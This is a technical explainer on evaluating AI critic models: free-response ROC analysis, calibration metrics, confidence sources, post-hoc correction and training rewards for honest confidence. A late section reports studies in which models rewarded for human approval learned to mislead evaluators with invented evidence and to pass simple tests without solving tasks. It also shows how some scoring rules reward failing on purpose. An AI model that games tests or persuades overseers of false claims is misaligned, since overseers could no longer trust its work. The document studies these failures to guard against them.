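An ROC curve needs one score per item, but a critic may raise five objections to a program that contains two bugs. Giving each program a single score credits the critic even when it flags the wrong line of a faulty program. *A Brief History of Free-Response Receiver Operating Characteristic Paradigm Data Analysis* describes the same problem in radiology, where a missed cancer and a false mark on the same image cancel out. According to *The FROC paradigm and visual search*, scoring by image makes expert readers harder to distinguish from inexperienced ones, so studies need more readers and images.

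Radiology researchers address this problem with free-response ROC analysis. The name comes from a 1961 hearing experiment in which listeners pressed a button whenever they heard a faint tone in noise, without knowing how many tones to expect. Readers of medical images similarly mark as many suspicious places as they like and rate their confidence in each mark.

The first step is to decide which marks are close enough to a real lesion to count. For a round lesion 10 mm across, *The FROC paradigm and visual search* suggests accepting marks within 10 mm of its centre, but it warns against a rigid rule. For a critic, this means deciding whether a flag identifies the actual mistake. The next step is to merge flags that describe the same mistake. CAD software tends to mark one spot several times, and its designers generally reduce these marks to one with the highest rating.

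The free-response curve plots the share of all real errors found against the average number of false flags per item. For example, a set of 20 programs might contain 10 bugs in total.

| Flags at or above | Bugs found | False flags | False flags per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% confidence | 4 of 10 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 60% confidence | 7 of 10 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 30% confidence | 8 of 10 | 30 | 1.5 |

The curve stops at 80% because the critic did not flag the other two bugs at any confidence. The horizontal axis has no upper limit, as *Extracolonic Findings* notes, so the area under this curve has no natural maximum.

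To summarize performance in a single number, researchers often use the area under an alternative curve, whose horizontal axis shows the share of sound items with at least one false flag above the threshold. Sun, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *A Unified Inference Method for FROC-type Curves and Related Summary Indices*, give a formula for this area, which is the chance that a random real error scores higher than the highest-scoring false flag on a random sound item. Errors without a flag and sound items without a false flag get the lowest possible score, and ties count as half. The area is therefore 0.5 for a critic that never flags anything and 1 for one that finds every error with no false flags.

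This area counts only the highest-scoring false flag on each sound item. A critic could add ten weaker ones to every item without lowering its result, although an overseer would have to read them all. Sun and colleagues also estimate the share of errors found at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is easier to interpret. Their method assumes that the scores of different marks are independent. They consider this more plausible for software than for human readers, but it rarely holds for a critic's flags on the same item.

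The audit of AI reviewers by Zubeldia and colleagues shows why the number of false flags per item matters. They had GPT-5.5 review machine-learning papers and compared a one-sentence prompt with detailed instructions.

| GPT-5.5's instructions | Planted errors found | Flags on 15 untouched papers | Clearly false flags | Clearly false flags per paper | Share clearly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
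| One sentence | 63.9% | 131 | 12 | 0.8 | 9% |
| Detailed | 81.1% | 69 | 9 | 0.6 | 13% |

With the detailed instructions, the reviewer found more errors and raised fewer false flags per paper, but it did worse when judged by the share of its flags that were false. That share rose because the instructions roughly halved the number of flags about general issues, which were rarely false.

Both axes also matter when developers reward a critic. *The FROC paradigm and visual search* gives the example of an observer guessing where the sun is behind thick cloud. If each correct guess earns a dollar and wrong guesses cost nothing, the observer will mark the whole sky. Developers who score a critic only on the bugs it finds would similarly encourage it to flag bugs everywhere.

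### Comparing stated confidence with results

Now suppose a critic raises 200 flags at three levels of confidence, and people check every flag.

| Stated confidence | Flags | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 70 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 10 points |
| 30% | 40 | 10 | 25% | 5 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share of objections that are right against the critic's stated confidence. The points of a calibrated critic lie on the diagonal. All three points here lie below it, so the critic is overconfident, and the gap is largest where its stated confidence is highest.

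The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of flags. If group *k* contains *n*ₖ of the *N* flags, with average confidence *p*ₖ and share right *r*ₖ, then

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) × |*r*ₖ − *p*ₖ|.

For the 200 flags, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.14.

The Brier score uses each flag separately. If *pᵢ* is the confidence stated for flag *i*, and *yᵢ* is 1 when the flag is right and 0 when it is wrong, then

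Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)².

A lower score is better. A flag raised with 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the sum if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Dividing the total of 48.2 by the 200 flags gives a score of 0.241.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model can bring its ECE close to zero by always stating its overall accuracy, whereas the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Under such a rule, a critic gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability.

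It is possible to see why by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, describe this split, which Murphy introduced in 1973. With *r* for the overall share of right flags, and groups in which every flag has the same stated confidence,

Brier score = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*p*ₖ − *r*ₖ)² − Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*)(*r*ₖ − *r*)² + *r*(1 − *r*).

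The first term measures poor calibration. The second, called resolution, measures how well the critic separates groups of flags that are often right from groups that are often wrong. The third depends only on the overall share of flags that are right, which is 55% here. For the 200 flags, the sum is 0.0235 − 0.03 + 0.2475 = 0.241.

We can compare this critic with one that states 55% for every flag, and with a version of itself whose three levels are reset to 70%, 50% and 25%.

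| Critic | ECE | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.14 | 0.0235 | 0.03 | 0.241 | 0.68 |
| Always 55% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.50 |
| Reset levels | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.2175 | 0.68 |

The constant critic has a perfect ECE but no resolution. The original critic partly separates valid flags from invalid ones, but its Brier score is only slightly better because overconfidence cancels 0.0235 of the 0.03 gained from resolution. Resetting its confidence levels recovers that 0.0235.

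The ROC area in this table compares each right flag with each wrong one, which makes 110 × 90 = 9,900 pairs. The right flag has the higher confidence in 5,100 pairs, and the two are tied in 3,300. Counting each tie as half gives an area of (5,100 + 1,650) / 9,900 = 0.68. Resetting the confidence levels doesn't change the area because it keeps their order.

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda, 2026) reports the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B on trivia questions. One way of rescaling the model's confidence lowered the ECE from 0.046 to 0.013, but a measure of how well the confidence scores ranked its answers stayed at 0.523.

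### Too few bins, too many bins, too few flags

When a critic can state any percentage, people usually sort its flags into bins, such as 60–70% and 70–80%, before calculating the ECE. Wide bins can hide miscalibration. For example, a critic might give 100 flags 80% confidence and be right about 60 of them, then give another 100 flags 60% confidence and be right about 80. It is off by 20 points at both levels and ranks the two groups backwards. But if all 200 flags go into a single bin from 50% to 100%, their average confidence is 70% and 70% of them are right, so the ECE is zero.

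Narrow bins contain few flags, so chance alone produces gaps. Because the ECE ignores the direction of each gap, these gaps add up instead of cancelling. A perfectly calibrated critic with 200 flags spread evenly over ten bins would have an average ECE of about 0.07, compared with about 0.02 for 2,000 flags. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) describes both problems, and Lin and colleagues warn that the choice of bins can change which method scores best.

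Researchers have proposed several remedies:

- *ECE-sweep*, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses, keeps adding bins as long as the share right still rises from each bin to the next.
- *V-ECE* (2026) replaces the bins with a trained classifier. To measure the average absolute gap, the classifier only has to work out whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each level.
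- *rankECE*, from Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, sorts the predictions by confidence and takes each one's outcome (1 or 0) minus its confidence. It multiplies this difference by that of the next prediction and averages the products. If the model is calibrated, the products average out to about zero. If it is overconfident in some range, neighbouring differences tend to have the same sign, and the average is positive.

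Chatterjee and Barber show that when confidence can take any value in a range, no amount of data guarantees an accurate estimate of the ECE without further assumptions. For example, a critic's flags could all be right at 71.01% confidence and all wrong at 71.02%, and a finite sample would not reveal it. Accuracy probably changes more smoothly than that in practice, and when it does, rankECE comes close to the true value of a version of the ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy.

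Many language models avoid the problem because they state very few distinct confidence values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers accounted for 78% to 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 100 for 68% of its answers, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 stated 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were right. For a critic that behaves like this, the simplest approach is to group flags by the exact number stated, without bins.

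Small samples remain a problem even then. In the 200-flag example, 70 right flags out of 100 give a 95% confidence interval of about 60% to 78%, so the critic's "90%" is clearly too high. But 10 out of 40 give an interval of 14% to 40%, which is compatible with the stated 30%, and 30 out of 60 give 38% to 62%, which is compatible with the stated 60%. Resetting all three levels to the observed rates would therefore partly fit the critic to chance. The reset also guarantees an ECE of zero on the flags used to set the levels, so new flags are needed to test whether it worked.

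Flags on the same item tend to be right or wrong together, which makes these intervals too narrow. Zubeldia and colleagues resampled whole papers to correct for this. They repeated the following step 2,000 times: draw 15 papers at random from their 15, allowing repeats, and recalculate each rate. For GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions on machine-learning papers, the overall detection rate was 81%, plus or minus 5 points. For citation errors alone, it was 58%, plus or minus 14 points. Song and colleagues also resampled papers, but calculated the difference between two systems each time, which is better for choosing between critics tested on the same items.

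### Averages that hide a failure

A critic's confidence can be calibrated overall but badly off for each type of error. Suppose the 100 flags reset to 70% confidence include 50 about mathematics, of which 22 are right, and 50 about other matters, of which 48 are right. The 70% is correct for the whole group, but an overseer who relied on it would trust the mathematics flags too much, since only 44% are right, and the others too little, since 96% are right.

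Differences this large occur in practice. On untouched papers, Zubeldia and colleagues found that 67% of mathematics flags were false in machine learning, while about 3% of general-issue flags were false across their two fields. In *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), language models looked for faults in written requirements. Their median precision was 0.29 when they objected that a requirement stated more than one thing, and 1.00 when they objected that it was incorrect.

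Severity also needs a separate check, since a critic could improve its overall figures by getting better at trivial errors. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* includes such a check. The revision it describes cut flags by about 98%, and all 21 evaluators then caught every egregious failure in the test. Before the revision, the weakest evaluator had caught 73%.

Confidence can also fall much less than accuracy when problems get harder. Wang and colleagues' trained model was 39.1% less accurate on the harder of two sets of mathematics problems, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Abbasli and colleagues' method had an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia questions and 0.412 on TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The method used different settings on the two sets, so the questions may not explain the whole difference. Even so, a low ECE on routine work is weak evidence that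 confidence will be well calibrated on work that invites a particular mistake.

When a critic follows an AI agent through a long task, the stage of the task also matters. Lin and colleagues measured agents' confidence during tasks of up to 50 steps and found that averaging over all stages hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a task.

### Errors that never got a flag

None of the figures for the 200 flags include errors that the critic failed to flag. They can also change just because the critic raises fewer flags. If it stops raising its 40 flags at 30% confidence, precision rises from 55% to 62.5%, but the ROC area among the remaining flags falls from 0.68 to 0.60. The critic's judgement of the remaining flags hasn't changed. The area falls because the flags that were easiest to rank below the rest are gone. ROC areas calculated from raised flags are therefore a poor way to compare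 critics with different thresholds.

The solution is to have the critic score every item, including those it would not flag, and to calculate the ROC area over all of them. Otherwise, people need to check a large random sample of unflagged items. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), people checked 31 answers that AI judges had passed, in agreement with the automatic labels, and found no missed errors. When people find no errors in *n* randomly chosen items, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true error rate at 3/*n*, or about 10% here. If only 5% of all answers contained errors, this result would be almost no evidence of how well the critic finds them. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 unflagged items with no errors.

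### A minimum set of figures

Developers rarely publish even the basic measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports on nine recent families of language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them. They want every benchmark result to come with a calibration score. For a critic, one score is not enough, because an overseer also needs to know about ranking, false flags and missed errors. A report should give at least these figures:

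1. The number of items, real errors and flags in the test, and how the testers chose the items.
2. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate at the threshold in use, with precision at the base rate expected in practice.
3. The ROC area over all items, including unflagged ones. For a critic that raises several flags per item, add the share of errors found and the number of false flags per item at three or more thresholds.
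4. The number of flags at each stated confidence, and how many were right. Readers can then calculate the ECE with any bins they like.
5. The ECE, with the bins used, and the Brier score next to the score for always stating the overall share right.
6. Sensitivity and the counts of right and wrong flags for each main type and severity of error.
7. The number of unflagged items that people checked, the number of errors they found, and the highest share of missed errors compatible with that result.
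8. A 95% interval for each main figure, calculated by resampling whole items.

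## Obtaining a confidence score and improving it

A critic's confidence score can come from the probabilities the model gives to its own words, a percentage it writes, repeated runs, a second model or a test. A useful example for comparing these sources is CriticGPT's objection that a user can bypass the check on /safedir with a similarly named directory.

### Where the number can come from

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. One confidence score is the average probability of the tokens in the objection. It takes almost no extra computation, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, and it reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. For example, "a similarly named directory" and "a sibling path with the same prefix" describe the same flaw, but the rarer phrase gets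 a lower score. Asking the model whether the objection is right and using the probability of "Yes" as the score avoids most of the effect of wording, but requires one more short call to the model.

Token probabilities are less useful when a model reasons before answering. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) observes that the model usually commits to an answer during its reasoning. The tokens of the written answer then have probabilities close to 1, whether or not the answer is right.

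Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage takes a few extra tokens and works with any model. But Dai and Wang found that models keep repeating a few high numbers. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many mathematics questions from three small open models. The models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers, and they gave high numbers to wrong answers too.

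Agreement among repeated samples is the share of runs in which the critic raises the same objection. If six of eight runs mention the similarly named directory, the score is 75%. This takes eight times as much computation as one run, and someone or something must decide which objections are the same. The score is also coarse, since an objection that the critic raises half the time on average could easily turn up in two to six of the eight runs. The bigger problem is that agreement measures consistency, so a critic that misreads the task in the same way every time will give a wrong objection a high score.

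A variant that uses less compute keeps the objection fixed and repeats only the model's assessment of it. Damani and colleagues averaged confidence over repeated assessments of the same answer, but the gain was modest because the model gave nearly the same number each time.

A second model can also learn to score objections from examples that people have judged. CriticGPT's reward model does this, but it predicts a rating that someone must convert into a probability. This approach requires many judged examples and running a second model. A probe uses less compute because it only applies a simple formula to the first model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text.

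Damani and colleagues compared several of these sources on the same answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that low confidence was sometimes appropriate. They also tested the scores on six other sets of questions.

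| Source of the score | ROC area, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ROC area, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Stated percentage | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

The model got 63% of the HotpotQA questions right, so an ECE of 0.37 and a ROC area of 0.50 suggest that it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time. Token probabilities ranked the answers best but were almost as overconfident. The classifier was well calibrated on HotpotQA but much less so elsewhere, so a scorer trained on one kind of work may be poorly calibrated on another.

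The ranking of confidence sources also changes with the task. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on mathematics, token probabilities separated its correct answers from its incorrect ones barely better than chance, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.52, while the classifier reached 0.78. So a developer has to compare the sources on the kind of work the critic will review.

The remaining source is a test that should fail if the objection is right. If CriticGPT's objection is right, the function will open /safedir-old/passwords, so the critic can create that file, call the function and check whether it opens the file. Suppose the objection had a 30% chance of being right before the test, and that such tests fail for 90% of right objections and, because of mistakes in the tests, for 5% of wrong ones. A failing test then raises the chance that the objection is right to 89%, and a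 passing test lowers it to 4%.

Test results change the probability more than any other source, but Dong found that many objections do not yield a usable test. For example, there is no test to run for a complaint that an essay's argument is weak.

### Correcting the scores after training

Once people have judged a few hundred flags, a developer can fit a formula that converts the critic's raw score into a better probability, without retraining the critic. Two common formulas work with log-odds. The log-odds of a score *q* are ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), which is 0 for 50%, 2.2 for 90% and −2.2 for 10%.

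Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T*. If *T* is above 1, every score moves towards 50%, which corrects a critic that is too extreme in both directions. Platt scaling uses two numbers, a slope *a* and a shift *b*:

corrected log-odds = *a* × (original log-odds) + *b*.

Developers usually choose the values that make the observed outcomes most probable. For the 200 flags in the earlier calibration example, this gives *T* = 2.3 for temperature scaling, and *a* = 0.59 and *b* = −0.40 for Platt scaling.

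Isotonic regression corrects the scores without assuming a fixed formula. It sorts the flags by score and computes the share that are right at each level. Wherever a higher score has a lower share right than the score below it, the method merges the two levels. For example, if 12 of 20 flags at 70% are right but only 10 of 20 at 80%, both levels get a corrected value of 22 out of 40, or 55%. It repeats this until the corrected values never fall as the score rises.

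| Stated confidence | Share right | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 72% | 71% | 70% |
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 46% | 50% |
| 30% | 25% | 41% | 29% | 25% |

Temperature scaling makes the lowest level worse, because those flags were already slightly overconfident at 30% and it pulls them towards 50%, to 41%. Platt scaling can lower all three levels because it includes a shift. The shift can also correct for a change in base rate. In the earlier example, multiplying the odds by 1/19 is the same as adding ln(1/19), or −2.9, to the log-odds.

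Isotonic regression matches the observed shares exactly here, as resetting the levels did earlier. It is more flexible than the other two methods, so it needs more judged flags to avoid fitting chance differences.

Like that reset, these methods don't make the critic better at separating right flags from wrong ones. Temperature scaling keeps the flags in the same order, as does Platt scaling with a positive slope. Isotonic regression can create ties but never puts a lower-scoring flag above a higher-scoring one.

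Adding information can help, though. In the earlier example of 100 flags at 70%, correcting the confidence scores for mathematics flags separately from the rest would lower the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.14, because the correction uses the type of error, which the original score left out.

### Rewarding honest confidence during training

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers in the first place. This requires a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. To see why the true probability is the best one to state, suppose an objection has a probability *p* of being right and the critic states *q*. The expected penalty is

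*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The critic's choice of *q* affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when *q* = *p*. If an objection has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 90% and 0.30 for stating 100%.

A payment scheme that looks reasonable can fail this requirement. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to judge whether AI-written programs were correct. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. Answering "unsure" earned $2. Someone who had no idea whether a program was correct would expect $5 from claiming full confidence, $3 from claiming 75% and $2 from answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues chose these payments to discourage "unsure"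 answers, and they warn against reading the stated confidences as true probabilities.

A Brier penalty on its own has another flaw when the model also chooses what to say. A model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets a perfect score, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of success loses 0.21 on average. Damani and colleagues therefore add a point for a correct answer:

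reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − Brier penalty.

The expected reward is *p*² − (*q* − *p*)², where *p* is the probability that the answer is right and *q* is the model's stated confidence. It is highest when the model picks the answer most likely to be right and states its true probability. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence now earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average.

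Some proper rules fail in this combination. The logarithmic rule, for example, gives a model that states confidence *q* a penalty of −ln *q* if it is right and −ln(1 − *q*) if it is wrong, with no upper limit. If a correct answer scores one point, an honest attempt with a 50% chance of success, reported at 50% confidence, would average −0.19, which is less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. Below a chance of about 65%, the model would score higher on average by failing on purpose.

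Damani and colleagues compared this reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers.

| Training set | Reward | Accuracy | ROC area | ECE | ECE on unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Correctness only | 72.9% | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
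| Mathematics | Correctness and Brier | 72.7% | 0.67 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Unlike a correction after training, the new reward also improved the ranking, with almost no loss of accuracy. Much of the gain disappeared on unfamiliar questions, where stated confidence was still off by more than 20 points on average. On mathematics, the separate classifier, with an area of 0.78, ranked answers better than the trained model did, so a developer who can run a second model may still want one.

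Training a model with the Brier reward improves its calibration more than asking it to analyse its uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on correctness for this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier reward reached 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it. The analysis more than doubled response length, to about 250 tokens.

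These models answered one question at a time, while a critic chooses how many objections to raise. Under this reward, an objection with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.01 on average. If not objecting earns 0, the critic gains by raising every objection it can think of. A fixed penalty for each objection would prevent this. With a penalty of 0.25, only objections with more than a 50% chance of being right would be worth raising. Alternatively, developers could make the critic give one verdict and one probability for every item, including items it considers sound.

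Training on numerical rewards requires knowing whether each answer was correct. *CritiCal* (2025) instead trains a model on written critiques of its confidence, because judging whether a score is too high or too low is easier than supplying the right one. With a small reasoning model on mathematics problems, this worked better than other ways of training on examples, even though the model that wrote the critiques was itself worse calibrated.

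### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model can state its confidence before it starts to reason or after it has an answer. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) argues that these two numbers mean different things and need different training targets. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it solves a question like this, so the target should be the share of its attempts at the question that succeed. After answering, it can judge that particular answer, so the target should be whether the answer is correct. If 6 of 10 attempts succeed, the first target is 60% for all ten attempts, and the second is 100% for the six correct ones and 0% for the other four.

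They trained models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters to state both numbers, and compared the final number with those from simplified versions of earlier methods. On the mathematics questions, the smaller model's ECE was 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that states confidence once and 0.092 for training with the reward of Damani and colleagues. The smaller model also had the highest ROC area, at 0.81. Its accuracy was 78.0%, about one percentage point lower than with training on correctness alone.

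The larger model gained much less, with an ECE of 0.022 compared with 0.029 under the reward of Damani and colleagues. Another method, in which the model states its confidence only before reasoning, reached 0.023, but its ROC area was 0.51. The model gave nearly the same confidence to every answer, and that confidence was close to its average accuracy. Finlay and colleagues also chose the best version of each model using the same mathematics questions on which they reported these results, so differences this small mean little.

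Results on unfamiliar questions are better evidence that the two targets matter. Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that the first number's target was the individual answer and the second's was the average. On mathematics questions, the smaller model's ECE was slightly lower with the swapped targets. But on each of three unfamiliar sets, both models had a lower ECE with the matched targets. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the larger model's ECE was 0.025 with matched targets and 0.143 with swapped ones.

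Even so, the method did not make confidence reliable everywhere. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, both models got only about 5% right, and ECE was 0.30 for the smaller model and 0.40 for the larger one. Reasoning also changed the smaller model's confidence only slightly on the unfamiliar sets, raising it by an average of 5 points when the answer was right and lowering it by 4 when it was wrong.

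Before reading a program closely, a critic could estimate how often its objections to such programs hold up. After writing an objection, it could then estimate how likely that one is to hold up. If the second estimate were much lower, the developer would know that the critic had found something to doubt in its own reasoning.

### Why habitual numbers survive training

Reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that the model actually states. Wang and colleagues show that the push towards a given number is

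(probability of stating it) × (its expected reward − the average reward).

Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence 999 times out of 1,000 and 30% once. Under the Brier rule, the push towards 30% is about 0.0004. If the model stated the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.11, 250 times as strong. A model that hardly ever states low confidence therefore learns to do so very slowly, however large the penalty for being wrong.

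CalibSFT addresses this by giving the model practice with the full range of confidence scores before reinforcement learning starts. It samples 50 answers to each question and sets each answer's target confidence halfway between the share of answers that are correct and that answer's own result (100% if correct, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 answers are correct, the correct ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. The targets still average 60% across the 50 answers, matching the model's success rate on that question.

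Because 61% of the targets were exactly 0% or 100%, the training set included an equal number of examples for each target value. The model was trained to state its confidence on all of these answers, but it learned reasoning only from the correct ones so that it would not learn the mistakes.

For Qwen3-8B trained with Damani and colleagues' reward, this step lowered the average ECE on eight mathematics sets from 0.145 to 0.086 and raised the ROC area from 0.82 to 0.86. On eight sets of general questions, the ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.18. The step also improved the average ECE and ROC area for the four other reinforcement-learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. The correlation between average confidence and accuracy across the mathematics sets rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

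The practice step was less useful on its own. It cut the ECE on general questions from 0.47 to 0.25, but the ROC area fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the model stated lower confidence without getting better at identifying its own errors. Calibration was also better with a finer scale. After both stages of training, the ECE on mathematics was 0.086 when the model could state any whole percentage and 0.159 when it could choose only "low", "medium" or "high".

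### What critics' own confidence is worth

Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured critics' calibration directly in *A-ProS*. GPT-4 or GPT-5 wrote solutions to 200 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. After each failed submission, one of three other models explained what was wrong and rated its confidence in the explanation from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these ratings to a scale from 20% to 100% and compared them with how often the next submission passed.

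| Critic | ECE with GPT-5 | Hints followed by a pass | ECE with GPT-4 | Hints followed by a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.366 | 9.6% | 0.398 | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.440 | 7.7% | 0.457 | 5.3% |
| Codestral-2508 | 0.499 | 7.1% | 0.530 | 4.6% |

The rating scale explains part of these gaps, because even the lowest rating counts as 20% confidence. That is 10 points too high for DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-5. A correct hint can also be followed by a failed submission, either because it identifies only one of two bugs or because the model writing the program misapplies it. If the critics were rating whether their diagnosis was right, these figures exaggerate their overconfidence.

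The scores still had some value. DeepSeek-R1 gave a quarter of its hints the lowest rating, and the success rate of its hints rose sharply with its confidence. Even at the highest rating, critics' hints led to a pass at most 30% to 58% of the time. A correction after training could lower such scores to realistic levels while keeping whatever ranking they contain.

Putting a critic's confidence into words won't help if that confidence contains little information. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether uncertain wording helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They ranked a model's answers by confidence, measured by token likelihood, a score the model stated, or the probability it gave to "True" when asked if the answer was correct. They then rewrote the least confident answers to sound uncertain, varying the share rewritten from none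 to all.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a model's confidence often does not indicate when it is wrong. If it did, rewriting only the low-confidence answers should work best. In most settings, however, the best choice was to rewrite every answer or none, and the gain was usually below 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The readers in this experiment were AI models. They agreed only moderately with 19 students in a separate check, so the result may not carry over exactly to people. The students judged 84% of answers correctly without an explanation and 81% with one, which gives little reason to expect that better wording would have helped.

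New information helped more than changes in wording. On mathematics, Zhu and colleagues had a model compare each answer with other attempts and point out where they disagreed, which raised the readers' score by 0.02 to 0.08. The same comparison gave mixed results on factual questions, probably because a model can repeat a false belief in every attempt. Having a stronger model check each factual claim raised the score on those questions by 0.03 to 0.09. This suggests that a critic should put effort into running a test or consulting an outside source rather than polishing how it expresses doubt.

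### Rewards for persuasion

All the rewards above depend on someone knowing whether the answer was right. It is cheaper to reward a critic whenever people accept its objections, but this changes what it learns. If a share *p* of its objections are right, and people accept a share *a* of the right ones and *b* of the false ones, then

acceptance rate = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose half of a critic's objections are right, and people accept 90% of the right ones and 30% of the false ones, for an overall acceptance rate of 60%. The critic can raise that rate to 75% by being right 75% of the time. It can also reach 75% without becoming more accurate, by making its false objections convincing enough that people accept 60% of them. If the critic's reward depends on verified truth instead of acceptance, making false objections more convincing doesn't increase it.

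A proper scoring rule does not solve this problem. If "correct" means that a person accepted the objection, a critic trained with the rule learns to predict acceptance. In the example, it would learn to state 75% confidence for objections that are right only half the time, and it would look perfectly calibrated in the developer's records.

Wen and colleagues trained small models to answer questions and write programs, using rewards that imitated human judgement. People then had three minutes to judge each answer or ten to judge each program, and were paid more for correct verdicts. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often and accepted many more of the wrong answers.

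| Task | What the reward imitated | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on a long passage | People's verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a long passage | General preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | The simple tests people write | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own. Faulty programs often passed all of these tests. People spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones and still made more mistakes.

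Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This supports the idea that the reward causes the problem, but the programming result shows that "verified" has to mean more than passing a test. The model in that experiment was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests, and it learned to pass them without solving the problem.

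Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Tulu3.1-8B, an open model whose developers published versions from several stages of its training. They tested AI readers on wrong answers to school mathematics problems that the readers had accepted when they saw no explanation. The readers caught 72% of these errors when given explanations from the model before preference training, but only 60% with explanations from the model after it.

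Neither study tested critics, and the evidence from critics is more encouraging. Training on human ratings reduced CriticGPT's false claims, but its raters knew which bug had been planted, which probably kept their ratings accurate. Programmers deciding whether to act on a comment don't already know where the bugs are, so rewarding a critic whenever they change their code would also reward it for sounding convincing.

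If developers score a critic on whether its objections later prove true, but leave out the objections nobody can settle, training may favour vague objections, because only those precise enough to settle can count against the critic. Requiring each objection to name an input, a line or a source that would prove it wrong makes it harder for the critic to score well by being vague, and gives the overseer something to check.

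## Choosing how sure a critic must be before it objects

A developer with a calibrated confidence score still has to decide how high the score must be before the critic raises a flag. Even a right flag takes an overseer time to check, and a false one can do further harm. In their December 2025 account of OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz and colleagues weigh these costs against the benefit. They want comments that maximize

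P(right) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm.

### The break-even confidence

Let *p* be the chance that a flag is right, *S* the cost it saves if it is right, *V* the cost of checking it, and *F* the extra harm if it is false, such as a needless change to sound code. The flag is worth raising when

*pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F* > 0.

Collecting the terms with *p* gives *p*(*S* + *F*) > *V* + *F*, so the critic should raise the flag when *p* is above

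*p** = (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*).

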